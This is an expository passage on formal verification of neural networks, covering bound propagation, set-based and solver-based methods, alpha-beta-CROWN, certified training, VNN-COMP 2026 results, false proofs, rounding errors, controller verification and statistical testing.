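*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) describes the procedure for a deep network. The procedure starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, and replaces each ReLU by a line. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. This leaves a linear formula in the sums that enter those ReLUs. The procedure writes those sums in terms of the previous layer and repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of this formula over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

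The procedure needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating the sum that enters each ReLU as if it were the network's output. A large network can have millions of ReLUs, so most of the computation may go into finding these intermediate limits.

### Sets, integer variables and logic

Some tools instead calculate the set of all values that each layer can produce. A zonotope is a simple kind of set for this purpose. It consists of a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The input square is a zonotope with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Weighted sums turn zonotopes into zonotopes exactly, but ReLUs do not, so the tool encloses each unsettled ReLU between two parallel lines. In the two-ReLU network these are z/2 and z/2 + 1. A new coefficient records the position between them, which gives

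ReLU(x1 + x2) = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

ReLU(x1 − x2) = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

The sum is e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, but the lower limit is worse. A sum of ReLUs cannot be negative, and CROWN would find y ≥ 0 by choosing α = 0. Zonotopes are still useful when a network controls a machine, because a tool can pass the whole set through the machine's equations of motion and back to the network. CORA, a zonotope tool from the Technical University of Munich, does this for tasks such as keeping a car at a safe distance.

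A star set also has a centre and directions, but any list of linear conditions can restrict its coefficients, so it can represent a triangle, which a zonotope cannot. This allows an exact method, in which the tool cuts the star at each unsettled ReLU into a part where the ReLU is on and a part where it is off, and follows both. For the two-ReLU network, the square becomes two triangles and then four. The number of stars can double at each unsettled ReLU, so NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, tries approximate sets first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that if a property is false, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it.

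Another exact approach turns the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a be the output of an unsettled ReLU and let d be 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give the standard conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

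If d = 1, the fourth condition becomes a ≤ z, so a = z. If d = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then search for the largest y. It usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. With l = −2 and u = 2, the third condition requires d to be at least a/2. Substituting this into the fourth gives a ≤ z + 2 − a, or a ≤ z/2 + 1. So relaxing the whole-number condition gives the same line as before.

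Satisfiability solvers treat "this ReLU is on" as a statement that can be true or false. To prove y ≤ 2, the solver searches for an input with y > 2. If it first assumes that ReLU(x1 + x2) is off, then y is at most 2, which is a contradiction, so it records that this ReLU must be on. If it next assumes that ReLU(x1 − x2) is on, then y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2. That ReLU must therefore be off, but then y = x1 + x2, which is again at most 2. No options remain, so no input gives y > 2. In a large network, a contradiction often involves the on/off settings of only a few ReLUs, and once the solver has recorded it, it can skip every later combination that includes those settings.

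NeuralSAT works this way, using limits on the network to find contradictions. Reluplex and its successor Marabou rely on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. They first look for values that satisfy everything except the link between z and a, then repair the ReLUs whose values do not match. They split a ReLU into cases only when repairs keep failing. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight complete tools on 79 image classifiers and found that the leading tools complemented each other and that none was consistently best.

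### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools combine quickly calculated limits with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The tool first calculates a limit for the whole input set and stops if that limit proves the property. Otherwise it picks an unsettled ReLU, splits the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off, and calculates a limit for each. It discards every case whose limit proves the property and splits the others again. It also searches for a counterexample, which would disprove the property, usually by changing an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.

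This method is complete if the tool handles each fully split case exactly, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. It is still useful if it runs out of time, because the worst limit among the remaining cases holds for the whole set. But in the two-ReLU network, stopping after one split would leave y ≤ 3, which is no better than the limit before the split.

A tool can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. This works well for networks with few inputs, because the lines fit more closely as the boxes shrink. But it never quite proves y ≤ 2, because some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where y = 2 and x1 − x2 = 0. In that box ReLU(x1 − x2) can still switch, so its upper line lies slightly above zero at the corner and the limit is slightly above 2. Small enough boxes would prove y ≤ 2.01, while splitting the ReLUs proves y ≤ 2 with three cases.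 Images are a bigger problem, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs just once gives 2^3072 boxes.

Linear bounds can also remove parts of the input set that no longer need checking. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, y can exceed 2 only where x1 is positive, so the tool can discard the half of the square where x1 is zero or negative. On the remaining half, z lies between −1 and 2, so the upper line is (2/3)·(z + 1) and the limit on y falls from 3 to 8/3. With this new line, y can exceed 2 only where x1 is above 0.5, and the tool can repeat the process. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) develops this idea for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that also train networks). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half when verifying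 Lyapunov functions, which show that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, currently the leading tool, won the 2026 competition. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose the two-ReLU network again decides "yes" when y is above 0.5, and we want to prove local robustness at (0.5, 0.2) for changes of up to 0.2. Then x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x2 between 0 and 0.4. The sum x1 + x2 is always positive, but x1 − x2 can be as low as −0.1, so one ReLU is unsettled. The lower line gives

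y ≥ (x1 + x2) + α·(x1 − x2) = (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 ≥ 0.3·(1 + α)

Setting α = 0 proves only that y ≥ 0.3, which doesn't settle the decision, but α = 1 proves that y ≥ 0.6, which establishes robustness. In a deep network, the same α can tighten the limit in one place and loosen it in another, so there is no obvious best choice. The tool calculates how the limit changes with each α and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves it, much as training adjusts weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the proof is sound wherever this search stops.

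Xu and colleagues found that limits improved in this way can be tighter than those from a linear-program solver. The solver finds the best limit for fixed l and u, while their method also adjusts the α values that determine l and u.

The β values deal with splits. When both ReLUs are on, y = 2·x1. Suppose we want to prove the lower limit y ≥ 0 in this case. Over the whole square, 2·x1 can be as low as −2, which is worse than the limit before splitting. But x1 = −1 does not belong to this case, because both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must be at least zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include such conditions by subtracting a multiple of each:

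2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

This is true for any nonnegative β1 and β2, since we only subtract quantities that are at least zero. With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels, and we get y ≥ 0. The tool finds good β values the same way it finds α values.

They also reveal impossible cases. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1, either ReLU can be off, but not both, because their two sums add up to 2·x1, which is at least 1. In the "both off" case, y is 0 and both sums are negative, so adding β times each sum to y gives 0 ≥ 2·β·x1 ≥ β, however large β is. The lower bound on y grows without limit as β increases, so the case contains no inputs and the tool can drop it. Without β, linear bound propagation can miss such contradictions, and Xu and colleagues had to call a linear-program solver to check for them.

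A cutting plane is an extra condition that every real input satisfies but some false solutions do not. With z/2 + 1 as the upper line, the linear program reaches y = 3 at the input (1, 0) by giving both ReLUs the output 1.5, although their real outputs are 1. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. At (1, 0) this limits the first ReLU's output to 1, which excludes the false solution. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two conditions gives y ≤ 2 without splitting.

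Mixed-integer solvers are good at finding such conditions, even ones that link ReLUs in different layers. Zhang and colleagues run a solver on a CPU to find them, with the solver's own splitting switched off, while a GPU explores cases. Each new condition gets a multiplier like β. With this addition, the tool verified twice as many problems in one hard set as the winner of the 2021 competition.

GPUs speed up linear bound propagation because it consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which they do very fast. They can also process many cases together, since each case needs the same operations with different numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports tens of thousands at once. Solvers for linear programs are much harder to run in parallel.

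Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older tool that solved a linear program for every case. On the smallest of three image classifiers, the older tool examined about 1,020 cases per problem and took 2,368 seconds on average. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing splits, examined about 510,000 in 226 seconds. That is roughly 5,000 times as many cases per second, although the older tool's figures came from an earlier study with different hardware. β-CROWN examined more cases partly because it kept working on hard problems that the older tool abandoned at the one-hour time limit. The older tool reached that limit on 36% of problems, and β-CROWN on 6%.

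### Where the time goes

Each unsettled ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. A tool rarely has to examine all of them, but how many it can skip depends on its limits and on which ReLU it splits first. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that the choice of ReLU determines how large a network branch and bound can handle. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a better rule for this choice reduced the average time on the same classifier from 226 to 118 seconds. With this rule, the tool picks a few promising ReLUs, calculates the limits that splitting each would give, and chooses the best. Each split takes more computation, but the rule more than halved the number of cases.

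Depth makes both problems worse. The upper line's error at z = 0 is −u·l/(u − l), so doubling the range from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] doubles the error from 1 to 2. Loose limits in one layer therefore make the lines in the next layer less accurate, which loosens the limits further. Wider ranges also contain zero more often, so ReLUs that are always on or always off look unsettled, and the tool may waste splits on them. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (*PRIMA*, 2021) warn that the error can grow exponentially with the number of layers if a tool handles each ReLU separately.

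The examples so far let each input change separately, which makes the input set a box. A different specification limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input, which makes the set a ball. If a tool encloses a ball in a box, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this factor is about 55. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, reduce this error by tracking how each layer stretches and tilts the ball. On five image classifiers, the share of images with a proof rose by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

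### The limit on handling ReLUs one at a time

With fixed l and u, the tightest straight-sided shape around the graph of an unsettled ReLU is a triangle bounded by the upper line, the horizontal line at 0 and the line a = z. A linear program that uses the triangle for every ReLU gives the best limit that any method can get by treating each ReLU as a separate function of z. For the two-ReLU network, that limit is 3. A method can get a tighter limit only by splitting or by using information that the triangles leave out.

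In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that this ceiling applies to a large family of tools that had seemed to use different methods. They used more than 22 years of processor time to calculate the best possible limits for a range of networks, and found them only slightly better than those of existing fast methods. The smallest change for which an attack succeeded was usually 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change they could prove harmless. Faster or cleverer versions of the same approach would therefore not close the gap.

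Several methods now get past the ceiling. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) bounds each ReLU in terms of its separate inputs instead of just their sum, as in ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. PRIMA bounds small groups of ReLUs together, usually three to five. In the two-ReLU network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both be large, because their absolute values add up to at most 2. A joint bound uses this fact to give y ≤ 2 directly. With PRIMA, Müller and colleagues proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks. The computation needed grows quickly with the size and number of groups, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calculates joint bounds only for a few ReLUs that seem to cause the most error.

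Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that larger groups do not remove the need for splitting, even if a tool bounds all the ReLUs in each layer together as tightly as possible. In their example, the first layer's two outputs, u1 and u2, can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). A convex relaxation that includes the two reachable points must also include (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which has a true minimum of 1 but would be 0 at (1, 1).

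The method uses convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. A convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), so the best possible lower limit is 0. Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that considering a fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem.

They also give two ways around it. One is to split the inputs into pieces, as in branch and bound, though joint bounds need fewer pieces than separate ones. The other is to add a polynomial number of ReLUs that leave the network's output unchanged but carry extra information from layer to layer, which makes the joint bounds exact. But exact joint bounds take a great deal of computation, so this isn't a fast way to verify every network. A fast way would contradict the NP-hardness results unless P = NP.

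### Training a network to be easier to verify

If the designer controls the training, another option is to produce a network with tighter limits. Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in this respect. A network that reads x1 directly gives the exact interval, −1 to 1, while one that recovers x1 from s and t gives −2 to 2. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first. Certified training adds the limits to the measure of error:

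loss = (1 − κ) · E(s(x), t) + κ · E(s_worst(x), t)

Here x is a training example, t is its correct class, and s(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes. E is the usual measure of error, which is small when the correct class has a much higher score than the others. The list s_worst(x) contains the lower limit on the correct class's score and the upper limits on all other scores, for any change to x up to the chosen size. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much these worst-case scores count.

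Suppose a network gives a scan of a tumour a score of 2 for "tumour" and 1 for "healthy". If E is the usual error, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, the ordinary error is 0.31. If interval arithmetic gives limits of 1 to 3 for "tumour" and 0 to 2 for "healthy", the worst-case scores are 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", with an error of 1.31. With κ = 0.5, the loss is 0.81.

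The training program can calculate how each weight affects the limits, so it can adjust the weights to narrow them. If the scores stay the same but the limits narrow to 1.8–2.2 for "tumour" and 0.8–1.2 for "healthy", the loss falls to 0.38. The lowest "tumour" score is then above the highest "healthy" score, so the interval calculation alone proves local robustness for this scan.

Such training also helps exact tools, because narrower ranges leave fewer ReLUs unsettled. Salman and colleagues cite work by Tjeng and colleagues in which a mixed-integer solver was fast on networks trained with linear limits and much slower on normally trained ones. They also mention a method that trains networks specifically to speed up the solver, though the networks then perform somewhat worse.

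Accuracy on unchanged inputs falls because the loss penalizes the calculated limits, which may be much worse than any output the network can produce. With interval limits, training would treat the two-ReLU network as though y could reach 4. The program can reduce this penalty by making weights smaller or by keeping more ReLUs always on or always off, but both restrict the functions the network can compute. A larger κ therefore usually gives more proofs but also more mistakes on unchanged inputs.

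Better limits reduce this conflict but may not remove it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that, for functions of one input, suitable networks can represent every convex function made of straight pieces, with exact limits from linear bound propagation. But Mao and colleagues cite a proof that the triangle method cannot give exact limits for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, even though this function is very simple. Joint bounds can be exact for a suitable network that computes it, so Mao and colleagues propose training networks for joint bounds instead.

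## How far the proof tools reach, and what their proofs leave open

Developers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Seven tools took part in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and 13 in 2026. The results are a broad record of what the tools can prove, but they include some wrong answers.

### The 2026 competition

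Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit that the problem's proposer sets in advance. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with a GPU or one with more processor cores. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues count 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so the tool showed that the specification was false in more than a third of the problems it settled.

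We can't infer from the 94% how often the tool would succeed on a network in use, because people chose the problems to compare tools. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) concern two text classifiers with only 128 ReLUs each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. Other groups are harder than a random sample would be. For one set of photographs, the proposers removed every image that plain linear bounds could handle.

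One group of competition problems can be compared directly with the larger set it came from. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the group, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool settled 95% of these 60,000 checks. Kaulen then picked 60 of them for the competition, most of which had taken more than 100 seconds or had run out of time. The same tool, with the same networks, settled 38 of those 60, or 63%.

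### Network size and difficulty

| Networks | Size of each | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten rules about the advice | 139 proved and 47 false, of 186 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 45 proved and 17 false, of 62 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | Local robustness | 123 proved, of 200 |
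| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Local robustness | none proved and 36 false, of 45 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Local robustness, from one pixel to all | 18 proved, of 18 |

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results. Parameters are the network's weights and constants.

ACAS Xu is the oldest of these test cases. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. The five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft. Each of the five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the network recommends the advice with the lowest score. In the original work, checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186. One of them, a zonotope tool called PyRAT from the French research institute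 CEA-List, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46 checks.

The tool proved every specification for VGG-16 but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. This is probably partly because some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel change, so few ReLUs in the first layers can switch. Every specification for the transformers lets all 3,072 inputs change, by up to 1/255 of their range. Transformers also multiply computed quantities by each other, and products are harder to approximate with straight lines than ReLUs are. These transformers, which the proposers had already simplified to make them easier to verify, classify only about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

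The traffic-sign networks recognise between 82% and 96% of German road signs. Even so, α,β-CROWN found small image changes that alter the network's decision in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.

Memory also limits how large a network the tools can handle. Linear bound propagation can need a coefficient for each pairing of a ReLU with an input. For a layer of 100,000 ReLUs and the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, that is 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the competition's largest GPU has 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods for training large models so that a tool does not have to keep all of this data on one chip. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a faster program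 for calculating bounds on networks with up to 13.6 million neurons. Even when a tool can calculate a bound, the bound may not be useful, because errors can build up from layer to layer.

Language models are larger still, and work on them has only begun. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a method for passing zonotopes through a language model layer by layer and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. The developers of NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT, which adapts this kind of set calculation to large GPT-type models. No problem in the 2026 competition involves a full language model.

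### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. Kaulen's six classifiers come from certified training, and their results are among the best so far. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. A change of 2/255 means every colour value may move by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

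| Images and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

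In the first row, the network classifies 8,354 of 10,000 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 6,604 of those 8,354. Each proof covers all of the roughly 10^2147 variants of a photograph, which are far too many to test, as calculated earlier. Of the other 1,750 correct answers, at most 658 lack a proof because the tool ran out of time. The remaining answers, at least 1,092, lack one because a small change to the photograph does alter the network's decision.

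Networks with these guarantees are less accurate on unchanged images. Normally trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The first network makes over three times as many mistakes as they do, and the 8/255 network gets more than four in ten photographs wrong.

It is also unclear which of the two networks for 2/255 is more robust. The standard one has the higher certified accuracy, but the tool ran out of time more than twice as often on the wide one. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, certified accuracy would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks ran past 1,000 seconds without an answer, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

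### False proofs

The organisers marked answers from eight of the 13 tools in the regular track as wrong. Agate had 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less serious. Agate's developer, for example, reports a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples.

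False proofs are hard to detect. The competition's organisers count a reported proof as correct unless someone finds a valid counterexample. The tool SobolBox tries many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports a specification as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer openly calls these answers unsound, but the competition credited the tool with 204 proofs. Under the scoring rules, such guesses raise a tool's total score as long as fewer than one in 16 turns out to be wrong.

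The vision transformers raise a similar doubt. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 specifications, while ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported all 200 as proved. ACT may be right, but Marabou also reported 100% on this set in 2023, and that result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The set's proposers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, so it may not reveal false proofs, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge.

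A better test uses specifications that are known to be false. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points and resist attacks everywhere else. During training, they rewarded these planted mistakes and corrected the network wherever an attack succeeded. They discarded every planted point that much stronger attacks could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. Any tool that reports one of the affected specifications as proved must contain an error.

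Three of the four tools tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average. Both tools used the same software library, which assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap, but in these networks they did. The developers have since fixed this bug, but it shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs in 29 of the 30 cases with hidden counterexamples, across two vision transformers and one other network, and the exact cause is still unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs, though it did not support the transformers.

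None of the tools gave a false proof for a plain ReLU network without pooling, which is reassuring about their most heavily used parts. The errors appeared where developers had extended the tools to other kinds of layer, and checking larger modern networks requires those extensions.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, as noted earlier, so even a tool without bugs can prove something that is false of the network as it runs. Take a network that computes

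y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 1 and 3. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so y is at least 1. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and outputs 0.

Weights in real networks are rarely so extreme, and rounding usually changes only the last few digits. That small change matters when an output lies very close to the limit in the specification. The order of the calculation also affects the result. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different computers may add the same terms in a different order, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. The verification tools also use rounded numbers. A tool can keep the limits it calculates valid by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers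 say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also complicates the judging of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the specification's conditions by a tiny amount. Under that rule, (1.00001, 0) could count as a counterexample to y ≤ 2 for the two-ReLU network, since y is 2.00002 there, even though y ≤ 2 provably holds for inputs up to 1. The 2026 competition required inputs to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers calculated the outputs themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that reported the counterexample still earned its points, but tools that had reported a proof lost no points.

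The adaptive cruise control problems in the extended track seem to include such a case. Of 50 specifications, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved and Vibecheck reported 17 as false. Those add up to 51, so the tools contradicted each other on at least one specification, yet neither lost points.

### Vibecheck and proofs for a separate checker

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, such as zonotopes, star sets and adjustable linear bounds, with a fast search on a GPU that may be new. It settled 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose developers have published work on its methods since 2018. The organisers found no wrong answers.

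That record is good evidence that the tool's 1,161 counterexamples are correct, because anyone can check them by running the network. It is weaker evidence for the tool's 1,947 proofs, because it means only that no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The same caution applies to tools written by people, as the average-pooling bug showed.

A better safeguard is to have the tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For y ≤ 2 in the two-ReLU network, the proof could list the four on/off combinations, with a short calculation for each. For example, when only the first ReLU is on, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives the limit of 2. The checker repeats the additions, using exact fractions if necessary, and confirms that the list includes every combination. This check does not depend on how the tool found the proof, so an error in the search cannot make the checker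 accept a false one.

Few tools can produce checkable proofs so far. Zhou and colleagues note that an early proof-producing method works with only one verifier. The proofs can also be very long, because a tool may have to split one problem into hundreds of thousands of cases. The organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. This would be a large improvement, because the competition could stop counting unchallenged answers as correct. But a checked proof would still usually apply to the network in exact arithmetic, and it would not show whether the specification was worth proving.

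### What a specification leaves out

A network can be locally robust and still wrong, like a classifier that labels every scan "no tumour". Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers because researchers know the right ones for their test images. A doctor with a new scan does not know the right answer, so the doctor cannot use a proof of robustness to decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

A specification may also allow only much smaller changes than those that occur in use. MetaRoom, another group of problems in the competition, concerns a robot's moving camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. But the camera moves less than it would on any real robot, for example by 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, or by 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

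Small changes are hard to define for text. The two small text classifiers in the competition screen messages to chatbots, for example to detect when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. It holds in 418 cases and fails in 662. A failure may be harmless, because the point where the classifier goes wrong may not correspond to any sentence. Even when the specification holds, the classifier may get a real message wrong, because a user can phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

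Specifications for ACAS Xu are closer to what people need from the system. One of the original ten requires, roughly, that the network not indicate "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this specification because the network's five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed rather than pixel values.

The aerospace company Collins proposed a similar set of problems for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its specifications are ordinary robustness conditions. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when sensor readings change, or to stay in an expected range for given readings. For example, a maintenance engineer could use a proof that signs of heavier wear never lengthen the predicted life of a bearing. Seven tools settled all 62 of these problems, and 17 of the specifications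 turned out to be false. This seems more useful than another robustness proof for photographs, because a violation identifies behaviour that an engineer would want to correct. Even together, though, these rules don't show that most outputs are accurate, because an estimate can move in the right direction and stay in range but still be months too long.

The language for writing specifications has been another obstacle. The old version of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, could not relate a network's output to its input or compare two runs of a network, so people proposing problems had to build parts of the specification into the networks themselves. For a model of a power grid, they added the physical equations as extra layers. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and non-linear formulas in one specification. One of the first sets of problems to require it tests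 whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that their outputs always move in one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 specifications.

### Networks that steer machines

A rule about one piece of advice is only a substitute for the real requirement, which is that the aircraft do not collide. To prove that they do not, the proof must include their movement. As described earlier, a tool can do this by passing a whole set of positions and speeds through the network and the equations of motion at each time step. Errors in the limits therefore build up over time as well as over layers.

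Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such problems. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks that tools can check in isolation. One problem is to prove that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. All four tools proved this in less than four seconds. For a small drone with four rotors, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting position and speed was made 100 times narrower.

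No one has yet proved that a controller will keep a spacecraft within its speed limit as it approaches another spacecraft, although simulations suggest that it does. The proof is difficult because the limit depends non-linearly on position. In another problem, where a robot must avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

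These proofs also depend on how accurately the equations describe the machine. In one problem, a controller that updates its command 20 times a second must bring a pendulum into a certain range of angles. Three tools proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, handles only controllers that update continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

The result of a check can depend on how people are assumed to behave, as it does for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The specification requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet from another aircraft, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within given limits. The tools could not efficiently follow every possible choice, so they tested fixed patterns of choices instead. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system meets the requirement if the pilot always chooses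 the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

At a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the tools found violations under both patterns, but no advice could have met the specification. The other aircraft starts at most 133 feet below. Even if the pilot immediately accelerates upwards as hard as the model allows, by the model's equations the vertical distance is at most 97.5 feet after two seconds. The violation may not mean danger, because the aircraft are then still more than 20 seconds away from meeting horizontally.

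## Statistical guarantees from sampled inputs

Many networks are too large for the proof tools, and many tasks have no exact specification. In these cases, engineers can still run the network on a sample of inputs and use statistics to draw conclusions about the inputs they did not try. An unlucky sample can make these conclusions wrong. But the method works for networks of any size, and some of its conclusions are about whether the network's answers are correct, which a proof of robustness does not show.

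### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so if p were 3/n or more, all n tests would succeed at most 5% of the time. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% after 1,000 tests with no failures, and about 0.47% if one of them fails.

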